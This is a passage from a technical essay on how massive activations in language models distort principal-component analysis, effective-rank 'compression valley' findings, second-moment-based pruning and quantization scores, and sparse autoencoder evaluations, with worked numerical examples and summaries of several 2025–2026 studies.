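Later studies support this. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found an average cosine of 0.46 between 1,000 random pairs of vectors from the speech model wav2vec2, as well as channels whose means were far above the rest. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) compared similarity measures on text encoders. Where the embeddings crowded together, the measures that beat cosine were based on ranks or on absolute rather than squared differences, which keeps a few large coordinates from dominating the score. Many text encoders receive extra training that makes cosine similarity reflect similarity in meaning, so the result for a raw language model may not apply to them.

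According to *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026), standardizing removes the bias toward high cosine similarity but leaves values that concentrate near zero and become hard to tell apart. With 4,096 independent channels, the cosines of random pairs have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016. Real channels are correlated, so the spread in a trained model can be wider.

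### One token and the first principal component

A single token can also determine PC1. Take a text of 512 tokens in LLaMA2-7B and suppose that only the first token has massive activations, 2,622 and 1,547. Let every other entry be Gaussian with a median magnitude of 0.2, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.297. The first token's squared length is

$$2622^2+1547^2\approx 9.27\text{ million}$$

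and the expected sum of all the other squares is

$$512\times 4096\times 0.297^2\approx 0.18\text{ million}$$

PC1 points along the first token's hidden state and accounts for $9.27/(9.27+0.18)$, or about 98%, of the variance. This share depends very little on what the other 511 tokens encode in their 4,096 channels.

PC1's share also depends on the length of the text. With 4,096 tokens and still only one spike token, PC1 holds 86%, and its share would fall to 50% at about 26,000 tokens. Splitting the same corpus into shorter sequences therefore raises PC1's share, even though the model is the same.

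The Gaussian background is a simplification, because real hidden states also have outlier dimensions and correlated channels, but the result is realistic. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured the middle layers of ten models on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text and found that PC1's share of the variance ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. PC1's dominance also distorts evaluations of learned feature dictionaries.

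Many papers condense all the eigenvalues into an effective dimension. With $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$, a common choice is the effective rank,

$$\operatorname{erank}=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\right)$$

which equals $k$ when the variance is spread evenly over $k$ directions. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) applies it to covariances between token positions and defines a model's bottleneck as the depth where it is lowest.

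In the LLaMA2-7B example, the effective rank of the hidden states is 1.2. Without the first token it would be about 480. If the other 511 tokens all lay along a single line, with the same total variance, the effective rank of the whole text would fall only from 1.2 to 1.1. A value near 1 is therefore almost no evidence of how many directions the other tokens occupy.

### Compression valleys

The effective dimension of hidden states often drops sharply in a model's middle layers and recovers near the end. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) traced this drop, called a compression valley, to massive activations at the beginning-of-sequence token. One earlier explanation was that the model discards information it doesn't need.

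They measured the entropy in the exponent above, using the uncentred table $X$ of hidden states with the marker included. Their proof starts from the fact that the largest squared singular value of $X$ is the maximum of $\|Xv\|^2$ over directions $v$ of length one. Choosing $v$ along the marker's hidden state $x_0$ gives a lower bound:

$$\sigma_1^2\ge \|x_0\|^2+\sum_{i\ne 0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i = M_0+\alpha R$$

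Here $\theta_i$ is the angle between token $i$ and the marker, $M_0$ is the marker's squared length, $R$ is the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, and $\alpha$ measures how well those tokens align with the marker. The leading direction's share of the total is then at least

$$p_1\ge\frac{c+\alpha}{c+1},\qquad c=\frac{M_0}{R}$$

In the LLaMA2-7B example, $c$ is about 50 and $\alpha$ is close to zero, so the bound gives 98% again. A large enough $c$ forces the entropy toward zero even if no two of the other tokens are alike.

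Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran six models on 7,500 school mathematics problems, and their measurements fit the proof. The entropy fell in the layers where the marker's length jumped, and the layer-to-layer changes in length and entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the upper bound on the entropy nearly equalled the measured value, and the alignment term contributed little.

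Removing the first feed-forward block's contribution to the marker in LLaMA3-8B kept the marker's length within twice that of the other tokens, eliminated the attention sinks, and kept the entropy at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of letting it drop to 0.02. The paper's text gives these entropy values in bits, but its plots label them as normalized entropy. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, massive activations develop in several stages, and the valley disappeared completely only when all the stages were removed.

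I think this is strong evidence that the valley mainly describes one token, though it isn't quite conclusive, because removing the marker also changes how the model computes every later token. Dropping the marker's row from the table and recomputing the entropy would avoid this problem without changing the model's computation. In a similar comparison, Delisle and Tan found that excluding the first position in Llama-3.1-8B reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, so no single direction dominates the remaining tokens in that model.

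Gemma-7B also has a valley, but for a different reason. Its marker is already large at the start, and the other tokens shrink in the early layers and grow again near the end. The entropy falls because the ratio $c$ rises, but RMSNorm rescales each token separately before a block reads it, so shrinking a token without changing its direction does not change the block's input. Fahradyan and colleagues describe the dominant direction as suppressing the contributions of all the tokens, which is true of their contributions to the entropy. In the model itself, a large first token can affect later ones only through attention.

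Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues nonetheless base a broader theory on the valley. They propose that early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it and late layers refine it. As evidence, they trained simple classifiers on each layer's hidden states and found that accuracy was highest at 25% to 75% of the model's depth. They suggest that compression helps classification by discarding irrelevant information. But the classifiers could also do well because the ordinary tokens' states contain a lot of information at that depth and aren't compressed. The entropy can't be used to distinguish these explanations because the marker dominates it.

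*Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) interprets near-zero entropy in the middle layers as a collapse of the token representations into very few directions, and proposes models that are narrower in the middle. Near-zero entropy doesn't show that ordinary tokens leave the width unused, though such models may work well for other reasons.

*Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) found a "middle-heavy" profile, apparently the reverse of a valley, in 58 models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. It studied the inputs of the down-projection, not the residual stream, so the two profiles can both be correct. It also set its threshold by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a token's vector. In training smaller models to imitate larger ones, distributing capacity according to this profile worked better than distributing it evenly, and inverting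 the profile worked worst.

### Centring, dropping tokens and robust estimators

Several simple treatments could stop one token from determining PC1. The table applies them to the 512-token example. The last column adds LLaMA2-7B's second spike token, which is the first period or newline and has values of 802 and 477.

| Treatment | PC1 share, one spike token | PC1 share, two spike tokens |
|---|---|---|
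| None | 98% | 98% |
| Subtract the mean over all tokens | 98% | 98% |
| Drop the first token | 0.4% | 83% |
| Scale every token to the same length | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Centring removes a value that is present on every token, such as that of a steady outlier dimension. It barely reduces a spike on one token in 512, because the spike moves the mean by only 1/512 of its height.

Subtracting a separate mean for each position would work better, because the first token's two massive activations vary by only about 5.5% between texts. If they vary together, as their fixed ratio suggests, PC1 would still account for about 13% of the variance after this subtraction, far more than any direction in the Gaussian background.

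The usual shortcut is to drop the first token, but this can fail because the second spike token points in the same direction and has the same effect. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 still held 99.7% of the variance after Delisle and Tan excluded the first position. Excluding tokens by the norm of their hidden states is safer than excluding them by position. Scaling all hidden states to the same norm avoids choosing a threshold, but it also discards any information in the norm.

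Statisticians have developed estimators for such cases. Fayomi, Pantazis and colleagues (2022), in *Cauchy robust principal component analysis*, start from the influence function, the rate at which an estimate changes when one puts a little weight on a single data point $z$. For the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$, with eigenvector $u$ and mean $\mu$, it is

$$\operatorname{IF}_\lambda(z)=\left((z-\mu)^{\top}u\right)^2-\lambda$$

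which has no upper limit, so a single point can change ordinary PCA by any amount. Their alternative replaces the squared distance $x^2$ of a point from the centre, measured along the component, with $\log(\sigma^2+x^2)$, where $\sigma$ is a scale estimated from the data. If $\sigma$ is 0.2, moving a token from 0.3 to 3,044 raises its squared distance by about 9.3 million but the logarithm by only 18. They prove that the influence of an outlier on the leading direction is then bounded under certain conditions, for example if the outlier isn't at right angles to that direction.

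Robust estimators describe what most tokens do, so they are useful for checking whether ordinary tokens have collapsed but poor for finding rare features. Choi and Marron (2019), in *Theory of high-dimensional outliers*, model an outlier as a point with unusually large variation along a particular direction. The coefficient along that direction has a small variance $\tau_1$ with probability $1-w$ and a much larger variance $\tau_2$ with a small probability $w$. In their example from cancer genetics, two unusual samples in a set of 30 reveal abnormal processing of a gene, so a biologist would want to find the outliers.

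The same model describes a rare feature in a language model. An estimator that gives less weight to rare, large values does so whether they come from a constant spike or from a feature such as "this token names a place". Replacing the values with their mean, as in the experiments on LLaMA2, can distinguish the two cases because it leaves a constant spike nearly unchanged but erases the feature.

### The loss for which second moments are exact

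Second moments also guide which weights to remove or how to round them. Here there is a good mathematical reason for using them. Suppose a linear layer computes $y=Wx$, and compression changes its weights by $\Delta W$. The expected squared error of the output is

$$\mathbb{E}\|\Delta W x\|^2=\mathbb{E}\operatorname{tr}\left(\Delta W\,xx^{\top}\Delta W^{\top}\right)=\operatorname{tr}\left(\Delta W\,M\,\Delta W^{\top}\right),\qquad M=\mathbb{E}[xx^{\top}]$$

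This loss depends on the inputs only through $M$, their uncentred second moment, so their kurtosis has no separate effect. Two sets of inputs with the same $M$ give the same error for every change to the weights, even if one set is Gaussian and the other consists of rare, strong features.

If the output also has an adjustable constant, the best constant cancels the average error, and the covariance $C$ replaces $M$. The difference can be large for outlier dimensions. In the invented table of eight tokens, the steady channel has an uncentred second moment of 400.5 and a variance of 0.5, so adjusting the constant would make the error from removing one of its weights about 800 times smaller.

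Wanda, a method for removing weights, uses only the diagonal of $M$. For $n$ calibration tokens, it scores the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ as

$$S_{ij}=|w_{ij}|\,\|X_j\|_2=|w_{ij}|\sqrt{n\,M_{jj}}$$

where $X_j$ is the column of values in channel $j$. Setting the weight to zero adds $w_{ij}^2M_{jj}$ to the expected squared error, so the score ranks single removals correctly within each output. With several removals, the cross terms $2w_{ij}w_{ik}M_{jk}$ matter too, and the score leaves them out.

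GPTQ, which rounds weights to a few bits, takes these cross terms into account. After rounding one weight, it adjusts the ones it hasn't rounded yet to compensate. If rounding changes weight $j$ by $e$ and all the others in its row are free to adjust, the smallest possible error is

$$\min_{\delta:\,\delta_j=e}\delta^{\top}M\delta=\frac{e^2}{\left[M^{-1}\right]_{jj}}$$

When two inputs have second moment 1 and correlation 0.9, adjusting the second weight to offset an error $e$ in the first reduces the expected squared output error from $e^2$ to $0.19\,e^2$. GPTQ fixes weights in sequence, so fewer adjustable weights remain to offset the errors in later ones.

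### Where the average misleads

These scores are exact for the average squared error of one layer's output, but users care about the model's predictions, perhaps including those about rare subjects.

Scoring weights by the average error their removal causes favours common inputs. Suppose one input equals 1 on half of all tokens, another equals 10 on one token in 1,000, and both are otherwise 0. Their second moments are 0.5 and 0.1, so if their weights are equal, removing the first input's weight causes five times as much average squared error. But on a token where the second input is active, removing its weight causes 100 times as much squared error as removing the first input's weight does when that input is active. Rare features may also be missing from the calibration text. If the text has 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, a feature that occurs once in a million tokens has a 77% chance of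 not appearing at all, in which case a weight used only for that feature looks useless.

The later nonlinear steps create a second problem, which remains even with unlimited text. Suppose two weights affect the correct next token's lead in score over its only serious competitor. Removing the first weight lowers that lead from 8 to 7.5 on every ordinary token. Removing the second matters on one token in 1,000, where it turns a lead of 4 into a deficit of 4.

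| Weight removed | Average squared error | Increase in average loss | Predictions that become wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.25 | 0.0002 | None |
| Rare | 0.064 | 0.0040 | 1 in 1,000 |

The common weight is four times as important as the rare one when measured by squared error, but the rare one is about 18 times as important when measured by the model's actual loss. This is because the softmax probabilities hardly change when the correct token is already far ahead, but change a lot when its lead changes sign. In an extreme case, adding the same amount to every token's score can produce an enormous squared error without changing the predictions.

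Such effects may partly explain why the query, key and value projections of Qwen3-1.7B differ so much in their sensitivity to rounding, even though they share the same $M$.

### Adding the gradient

Estimates based on Fisher information try to include the rest of the network. They measure a weight's importance by the average squared gradient of the loss. For a linear layer, the gradient at one token is $g x^{\top}$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The full matrix for a large layer is too big to store, so the Kronecker-factored approximation splits it into two smaller ones:

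$$F=\mathbb{E}\left[xx^{\top}\otimes gg^{\top}\right]\approx \mathbb{E}\left[xx^{\top}\right]\otimes\mathbb{E}\left[gg^{\top}\right]$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The activation factor on the left is again $M$. For a single weight, the approximation replaces $\mathbb{E}[x_j^2g_i^2]$ with $\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[g_i^2]$, so the error is the covariance between the squared input and the squared gradient. This covariance is a fourth-order quantity, so it can't be determined from the second-moment matrices of the inputs and gradients.

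The factored value can be too large or too small. Suppose an input equals 10 on one token in 1,000 and 0 otherwise, and the gradient is 1 on that token and 0.01 on the rest. The exact value is 0.1, and the factored one is 0.00011, about 900 times too small, because the approximation averages the large gradient with the small ones on tokens where the input is zero.

Now take a spike token in a text of 512 tokens. Let its input be 1,000 and its gradient 1/46, because RMSNorm divides the gradient that reaches a LLaMA2-7B spike token by about 46, and let both be 1 at every other token. The exact value is 1.9, and the factored one is about 1,950, or 1,000 times too large. (In a real model the gradient may be less small, since many later tokens send gradients back to an attention sink.)

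### Normalized and unnormalized inputs

As with rounding, a spike distorts these scores less where RMSNorm has normalized the layer's input. Before the learned scales are applied, every token's vector has the same norm, so one spike token in 512 contributes only 1/512 of the total second moment. The spike still has a large effect on its own channels. A normalized value of 56 on that one token raises a channel's second moment from 1 to about 7, and its Wanda score by a factor of 2.7. The learned scales can increase or reduce this effect.

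The down-projection has no such protection. If one of its inputs is 1,000 at the spike token and about 1 elsewhere, that input's second moment is roughly 1,950, and a weight on it gets a Wanda score 44 times that of an equal weight on an ordinary input. That single token then nearly determines which of the layer's weights Wanda keeps.

A high score may be right in the layer that creates the massive activations, because removing a single weight there can ruin the model. The Fisher estimate could miss this damage even without the factored approximation, because it describes the effect of small changes. RMSNorm makes the rest of the network insensitive to small changes in a spike's size, but removing the spike altogether is a large change. A high score has no such justification by itself in the layer near the end of the network that cancels the spike.

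One can reduce the distortion by leaving spike tokens out of the calibration average and separately protecting the few weights that create them. This doesn't help rare features, whose second moments are small because the features are seldom active. To measure how much compression harms them, one could remove the same number of weights from two copies of the model, using an ordinary score for one and a score that counts rare tokens more heavily for the other. One could then compare the copies' loss on common and rare tokens separately, or their accuracy on facts grouped by how often the training text mentions them. Average perplexity is a poor substitute because it weights tokens by frequency, as the ordinary score does.

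## Sparse autoencoders and massive activations

Researchers also minimize a sum of squares when they train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rebuild each hidden state from a few active directions in a large learned dictionary. They often use the same sum to evaluate the finished dictionary. Delisle and Tan show in a preprint that massive activations distort both this evaluation and the usual method of identifying the most important directions.

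### The TopK autoencoder

For a hidden state $x$, a TopK autoencoder computes

$$z = \operatorname{TopK}_k\!\left(\operatorname{ReLU}(W(x-\mu)+b)\right), \qquad \hat x = \mu + c + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

where $\mu$ is the average hidden state and $b$ and $c$ are learned constants. The matrix $W$ gives every dictionary direction $d_j$ a score. ReLU turns negative scores into zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest. The sum then rebuilds the hidden state from the surviving directions, which all have length one. Papers call these directions features or latents, although nothing guarantees that each one stands for a property the model uses.

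Delisle and Tan trained such autoencoders on the same ten models and 5 million tokens they used to measure PC1's share. Each dictionary had four times as many features as the model has channels, and at most 64 could be active on a token. They repeated the training with different random starting weights, up to five times for most models.

### Splitting the variance explained

The usual grade is the variance explained, $1-U$, where $U$ is the unexplained fraction:

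$$U = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat x\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x-\mu\|^2} = w_1 U_1 + (1-w_1)\,U_\perp$$

The right-hand side splits the error into two orthogonal parts. $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, $U_1$ is the unexplained fraction of the variance along PC1, and $U_\perp$ is the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance. The autoencoders reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so $U$ is close to $(1-w_1)\,U_\perp$.

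In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 holds 99.888% of the variance. The autoencoder fails to explain 33.0% of the rest, but this is only $0.00112 \times 0.330$, or 0.037%, of the total variance. It therefore explains 99.96% of the total.

| Model | PC1's share | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
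| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 890 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3 |

Qwen's autoencoder ranks first of these five by the total and Gemma's ranks last, but when PC1 is excluded, Gemma's ranks second and Qwen's ranks last.

### Many ways to rebuild one direction

An autoencoder could rebuild PC1 with a single feature that points along it. But it could also use two features that lean to opposite sides. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction, $u$ any direction at right angles to it, and

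$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u, \qquad a\,v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-)$$

The parts along $u$ cancel, and the result is exact for every angle $\theta$ below 90 degrees and every choice of $u$. TopK limits how many features are active but not how strongly they activate, so the training objective has the same value for all of these solutions. Runs with different starting weights reach different solutions.

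The same construction explains why such features look important. Researchers commonly measure a feature's importance by setting $z_j$ to zero and recording how much the model's loss rises. Suppose a spike token has $a = 3{,}000$ and $\cos\theta = 0.2$. Each of the two features then has a strength of 7,500. Removing one leaves an error of 1,500 along PC1 and about 7,350 along $u$, because nothing cancels the other feature's component along $u$. Removing both leaves an error of 3,000 along PC1. The squared error from removing one feature is more than six times that from removing both.

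Delisle and Tan ranked all features by this test and looked for each one in the dictionaries from other runs. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with some feature in the other dictionary was at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Across the five most affected models, the average number of features without a match ranged from 43.5 to 48 for the top 50 and from 19 to 27 for a random 50.

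*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) matches features more strictly, pairing them one to one and comparing encoder weights as well as decoder directions. Stricter matching would hardly change the GPT-2 result, since one-to-one matching changed the top-50 rate by less than 0.3 points.

The unmatched features at the top are mostly the ones that reconstruct PC1. Delisle and Tan measured each feature's alignment with PC1 by the squared cosine. Features with an alignment below 0.01 recurred at the normal rate for the whole dictionary. Each model also had 38 to 106 features with intermediate alignment, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. Tiles made up about 1% of the active dictionary, and at most 2.6% of them recurred. Features that pointed almost exactly along PC1 recurred in every run.

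A follow-up experiment tested whether the damage comes from broken cancellation by removing only the part of each top-50 feature that lies outside PC1. In GPT-2, Qwen and two Pythia models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage, even though the reconstruction of PC1 stayed intact.

The results depend on the choice of ablation, as they did for massive activations themselves. When Delisle and Tan replaced each active value with another active value of the same feature rather than with zero, the shared portion of GPT-2's top 50 rose from 5.5% to 83%. It reached only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B and 52% in Qwen. Leaving the first token's prediction out of the loss also raised the GPT-2 figure, to 70%, without retraining. The problem in GPT-2 therefore comes largely from how zeroing a feature affects one position, while in Pythia-1.4B it persists with more realistic replacement values.

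### Penalizing large activations

If the training objective allows too many solutions, changing it to favor some of them should lead different runs to the same one. Delisle and Tan added a penalty $\beta\sum_j z_j$ on the feature strengths to the loss. Because every $d_j$ has length one, the strengths needed to rebuild a vector add up to at least the vector's length. The sum equals that length only if every active feature points in the vector's direction. In the example above, the strengths add up to 15,000 for the pair of features and 3,000 for a single aligned feature.

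With $\beta = 0.3$, sharing among GPT-2's top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The number of active features per token and the error outside PC1 both changed by less than 1%. Autoencoders with such a penalty instead of TopK had sharing rates of 95% to 100% in all eight models in that comparison.

However, the penalty didn't concentrate PC1 in one feature. The number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to 1,307, and they still made up 73% of the top 50, but separate runs now found similar ones. This supports the claim that the original objective did not determine the solution, but the simple example, with its single aligned feature, is a poor description of what training found. The strength of the penalty also has to be chosen carefully, because $\beta = 0.3$ left only about 53 features in use in another set of GPT-2 runs, which clipped large gradients.

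### Removing PC1 before training

The more direct test is to remove PC1 from the activations before training the autoencoder, then add it back to the reconstruction before the language model continues, because the model depends on it. When Delisle and Tan fixed PC1 at its overall average, Qwen's loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4. In Llama-3.1-8B, fixing it at its average for each position left the loss unchanged, which fits the earlier finding that massive activations act as constants.

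The table shows the percentage of features that recur in another run. The last column uses the original dictionary but excludes features with a PC1 alignment of 0.01 or more from the ranking.

| Model | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50, PC1 removed | Top 50, aligned features left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% | 77.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
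| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 92.0% |

In the seven models whose top features recurred less often than the dictionary's features overall, removing PC1 raised the top features' recurrence rate from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Filtering the ranking works about as well and needs no retraining, so it is the obvious first step for anyone with an existing dictionary.

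Removing PC1 also improved the reconstruction of everything else, by 34% in Qwen and by 1% to 5% in the other models. On spike tokens, the original autoencoders used about 63 of their 64 active features to reconstruct PC1. The new method stores PC1's value separately, which gives it one extra number per token. When it used one fewer feature to offset this, it kept 99% of the improvement in Qwen and 68% to 80% in three other models.

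### Where the problem is absent or remains

Both Gemma 2 models had reproducible top features before PC1 was removed, and removing it changed little. PC1 accounts for less of the variance in these models, at 70% to 78%. The problem also depends on the layer. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 features recur without any correction.

Leaving out the first token ends PC1's dominance in Llama-3.1-8B but not in Qwen. The Llama result requires the beginning-of-text marker. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama without the marker, PC1 still explained 91% of the variance after they excluded the first token.

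More reproducible features aren't always more useful. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers on 20 features at a time for four text classification tasks, and average accuracy changed by less than one point in every model. They also had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict where the feature is active, a test on which guessing scores 0.5. For the top features, the score rose from 0.55 to 0.73 in Pythia-1.4B but fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.80 to 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B. The Llama and Gemma scores also fell when the describing and predicting models swapped roles. In Llama, the features that rebuild PC1 are active almost only at the beginning-of-text marker, a pattern that is easy to describe and predict, so some of the original score may reflect trivial features.

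Leaving out PC1-aligned features gave clearer gains in a test of causal control. Delisle and Tan edited five features to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" when the subject changed. With features from the original top 50, the edit never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. Without the PC1-aligned features, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, it worked about 64% of the time with either ranking.

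Only 44% to 68% of features in the whole dictionary recur across runs, with or without PC1. Massive activations therefore explain why the top of the ranking is so unstable, but most of the disagreement between runs has other causes.

### Released dictionaries

Delisle and Tan also tested dictionaries that other groups had published. They divided the unexplained fraction outside PC1 by the total unexplained fraction, so a ratio of 1 means that PC1 doesn't inflate the score. The median ratio was 2.1 for Google's Gemma Scope 2 and between 1.02 and 1.05 for the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. Individual layers can have ratios well above the median, such as 1.56 in the middle of Gemma-2-9B.

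Preprocessing accounts for much of the difference. *Llama Scope* (2024) excludes the markers at the beginning and end of each text from the training data. OpenAI's dictionaries first centre each hidden state and scale it to a fixed length. The same GPT-2 dictionary has a ratio of 1.03 in those normalized units and 10.9 in the model's original units.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of autoencoders for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, had a median ratio of 98.8 on unfiltered text. Its developers had removed hidden states with extreme norms from the training data but didn't state their threshold. Delisle and Tan tried thresholds of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. In the early and middle layers, each threshold removed about 0.8% of tokens and lowered the ratio to about 1.03. In one middle-layer dictionary, this filter raised the total unexplained fraction from 23% to 33%, because the score no longer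 included the spike tokens, whose variance was huge and mostly well reconstructed.

The ratio also depends on text length. For a published Pythia-160M dictionary, it was 8.1 on texts of 128 tokens and 1.5 on texts of 2,049 tokens, where spike tokens make up a smaller share.

### Whitening, filtering and normalization

Whitening is a broader remedy than removing PC1. It rescales every principal component to nearly the same variance:

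$$y_i = \frac{v_i^{\top}(x-\mu)}{\sqrt{\lambda_i+\epsilon}}$$

where $v_i$ is the $i$-th component, $\lambda_i$ its variance and $\epsilon$ a small constant. Delisle and Tan compared it with other treatments on Qwen-2.5-7B, undoing each transformation before measuring the error. The last column gives the language model's loss when it continues from the reconstruction.

| Treatment | Unexplained, total | Outside PC1 | Outside PC1, ordinary tokens | Loss |
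|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.040% | 32.3% | 27.8% | 2.505 |
| PC1 removed | 0.025% | 20.2% | 23.6% | 2.465 |
| Whitening | 0.096% | 19.6% | 22.8% | 2.465 |
| Every token centred and scaled to the same length | 0.059% | 47.4% | – | 2.656 |
| Training without high-norm tokens | 31.5% | over 25,000% | 34.3% | 2.866 |

With whitening, the autoencoder scores more than twice as badly on the standard metric as with no treatment, but it reconstructs the content outside PC1 much better. Whitening performs about as well as removing PC1, and in Qwen the two operations are nearly the same. Delisle and Tan set $\epsilon$ to a ten-thousandth of PC1's variance, which is about 300 times the average variance of Qwen's other components. $\epsilon$ therefore dominates the denominators for those components, so whitening mostly shrinks PC1 relative to everything else.

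A dictionary trained without high-norm tokens fails badly on them, so anyone who uses it must exclude those tokens too. On ordinary tokens, excluding them from training worked as well as removing PC1 in GPT-2 but worse than no treatment in Qwen, for reasons Delisle and Tan do not explain.

Scaling every token's hidden state to the same length stops a few tokens from dominating the loss. *ScopeSAE* (2026) does this by standardizing each hidden state across its channels, then divides each token's squared error by the squared length of its standardized vector. The division changes almost nothing, because the standardized vectors already have the same length. In Qwen, this kind of normalization raised the error outside PC1, at least when measured in the original units, where a small relative error on a spike token is still a large absolute error.

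Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. In TopK autoencoders, whitening reduced variance explained from 84% to 79% but raised the accuracy of single-feature classifiers from 75.4% to 80.9%. In autoencoders with a magnitude penalty, it also made it easier to remove an unwanted association, such as the one between gender and profession, by deleting features, but it made no significant difference to such removal in TopK autoencoders.

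Removing PC1 probably does not explain the gain in accuracy. In the same two models, Delisle and Tan found that removing PC1 changed the accuracy of one-feature classifiers by less than a point, though they used other layers and tasks. Whitening also evens out the remaining components, unless $\epsilon$ is large. As Sarawatula and Klindt acknowledge, this may waste dictionary features on components that are noise.

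### Scoring by direction

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, change the encoder instead of the data. In a standard autoencoder, doubling a token's length doubles the weighted sum behind every feature's score, although RMSNorm removes most of this difference before the next block reads the token. With $x$ centred, their score is

$$s_j(x) = e^{b}\,\|x\|^{a}\cos(x, w_j) + b_j$$

where $w_j$ is the encoder's weight vector for feature $j$. An exponent of $a = 1$ gives the standard score, up to a constant, and $a = 0$ ignores length. Training chose 0.26 when all features shared one exponent. When each had its own, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

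In the middle of Qwen3-8B, the version with separate exponents raised the accuracy of one-feature classifiers from 66.7% to 81.3%. The gain was only 3.4 points in Gemma-2-2B, and it disappeared in the deep layers of models with LayerNorm. The standard dictionary was better for sentiment. In Qwen3-8B, most features of the standard dictionary had no counterpart in the version with separate exponents, and 86% of these unmatched features' activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. Another language model could interpret about a fifth of the features in each dictionary.

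Both dictionaries explained 77% of the variance, even though the standard one reconstructed the high-norm quarter of tokens at 9.5 times their actual norm. These figures are compatible only if a few tokens with enormous norms account for most of the total variance, so equal scores are weak evidence that the dictionaries reconstruct equally well. Cosine scoring also keeps the ordinary squared-error loss, so the autoencoder still has to reconstruct spike tokens at full size, and the new score does not determine a unique way to do this.

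### Dense features

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens and hard to interpret, are not just by-products of training the autoencoder. They took the features active on more than 10% of tokens in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace these features span from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on the result. It learned far fewer dense features than the original autoencoder or a control trained after removing the subspace of an equal number of sparser features.

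They also found plausible functions for many dense features. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others promote words that begin with a particular letter. One pair affects how uncertain the model's prediction is. Removing one of these two features changed the uncertainty much less when the RMSNorm scaling factor stayed fixed, so the feature seems to act by rescaling the rest of the vector.

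Their test shows that the activations contain a dense signal, but not that the autoencoder splits this signal into the right pieces. PC1, for example, is real and the language model depends on it, yet the tiles that rebuild it differ from run to run.

Many dense features come in pairs that point in opposite directions, which is a natural way to represent one line because a feature's strength can't be negative. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues include features that reconstruct the first principal component (PC1) among their dense types. If these features point along PC1, they resemble the aligned features that recur in every run, two of which appear in Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. Tiles don't have to be dense. In GPT-2, tokens with very large norms make up 1.4% of the text, and on the other tokens only about three of the 64 active features have a PC1 alignment of 0.01 or more.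 Discarding dense features would therefore remove some meaningful ones and leave many tiles in place.

### Rare features after PC1 is gone

After PC1 is removed, the squared-error loss still applies to all other directions. As with the weight-importance scores, averaging squared errors over tokens favours common inputs, so using dictionary space for a weak but common feature can reduce the loss more than using it for a strong but very rare one.

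An autoencoder still handles rare features better than PCA does, because a feature counts toward the limit of 64 per token only on tokens where it is active. In GPT-2, the 64 largest principal components after PC1 leave 54% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Choosing the best 64 components separately for each token leaves 36% unexplained, and the autoencoder leaves 14%.

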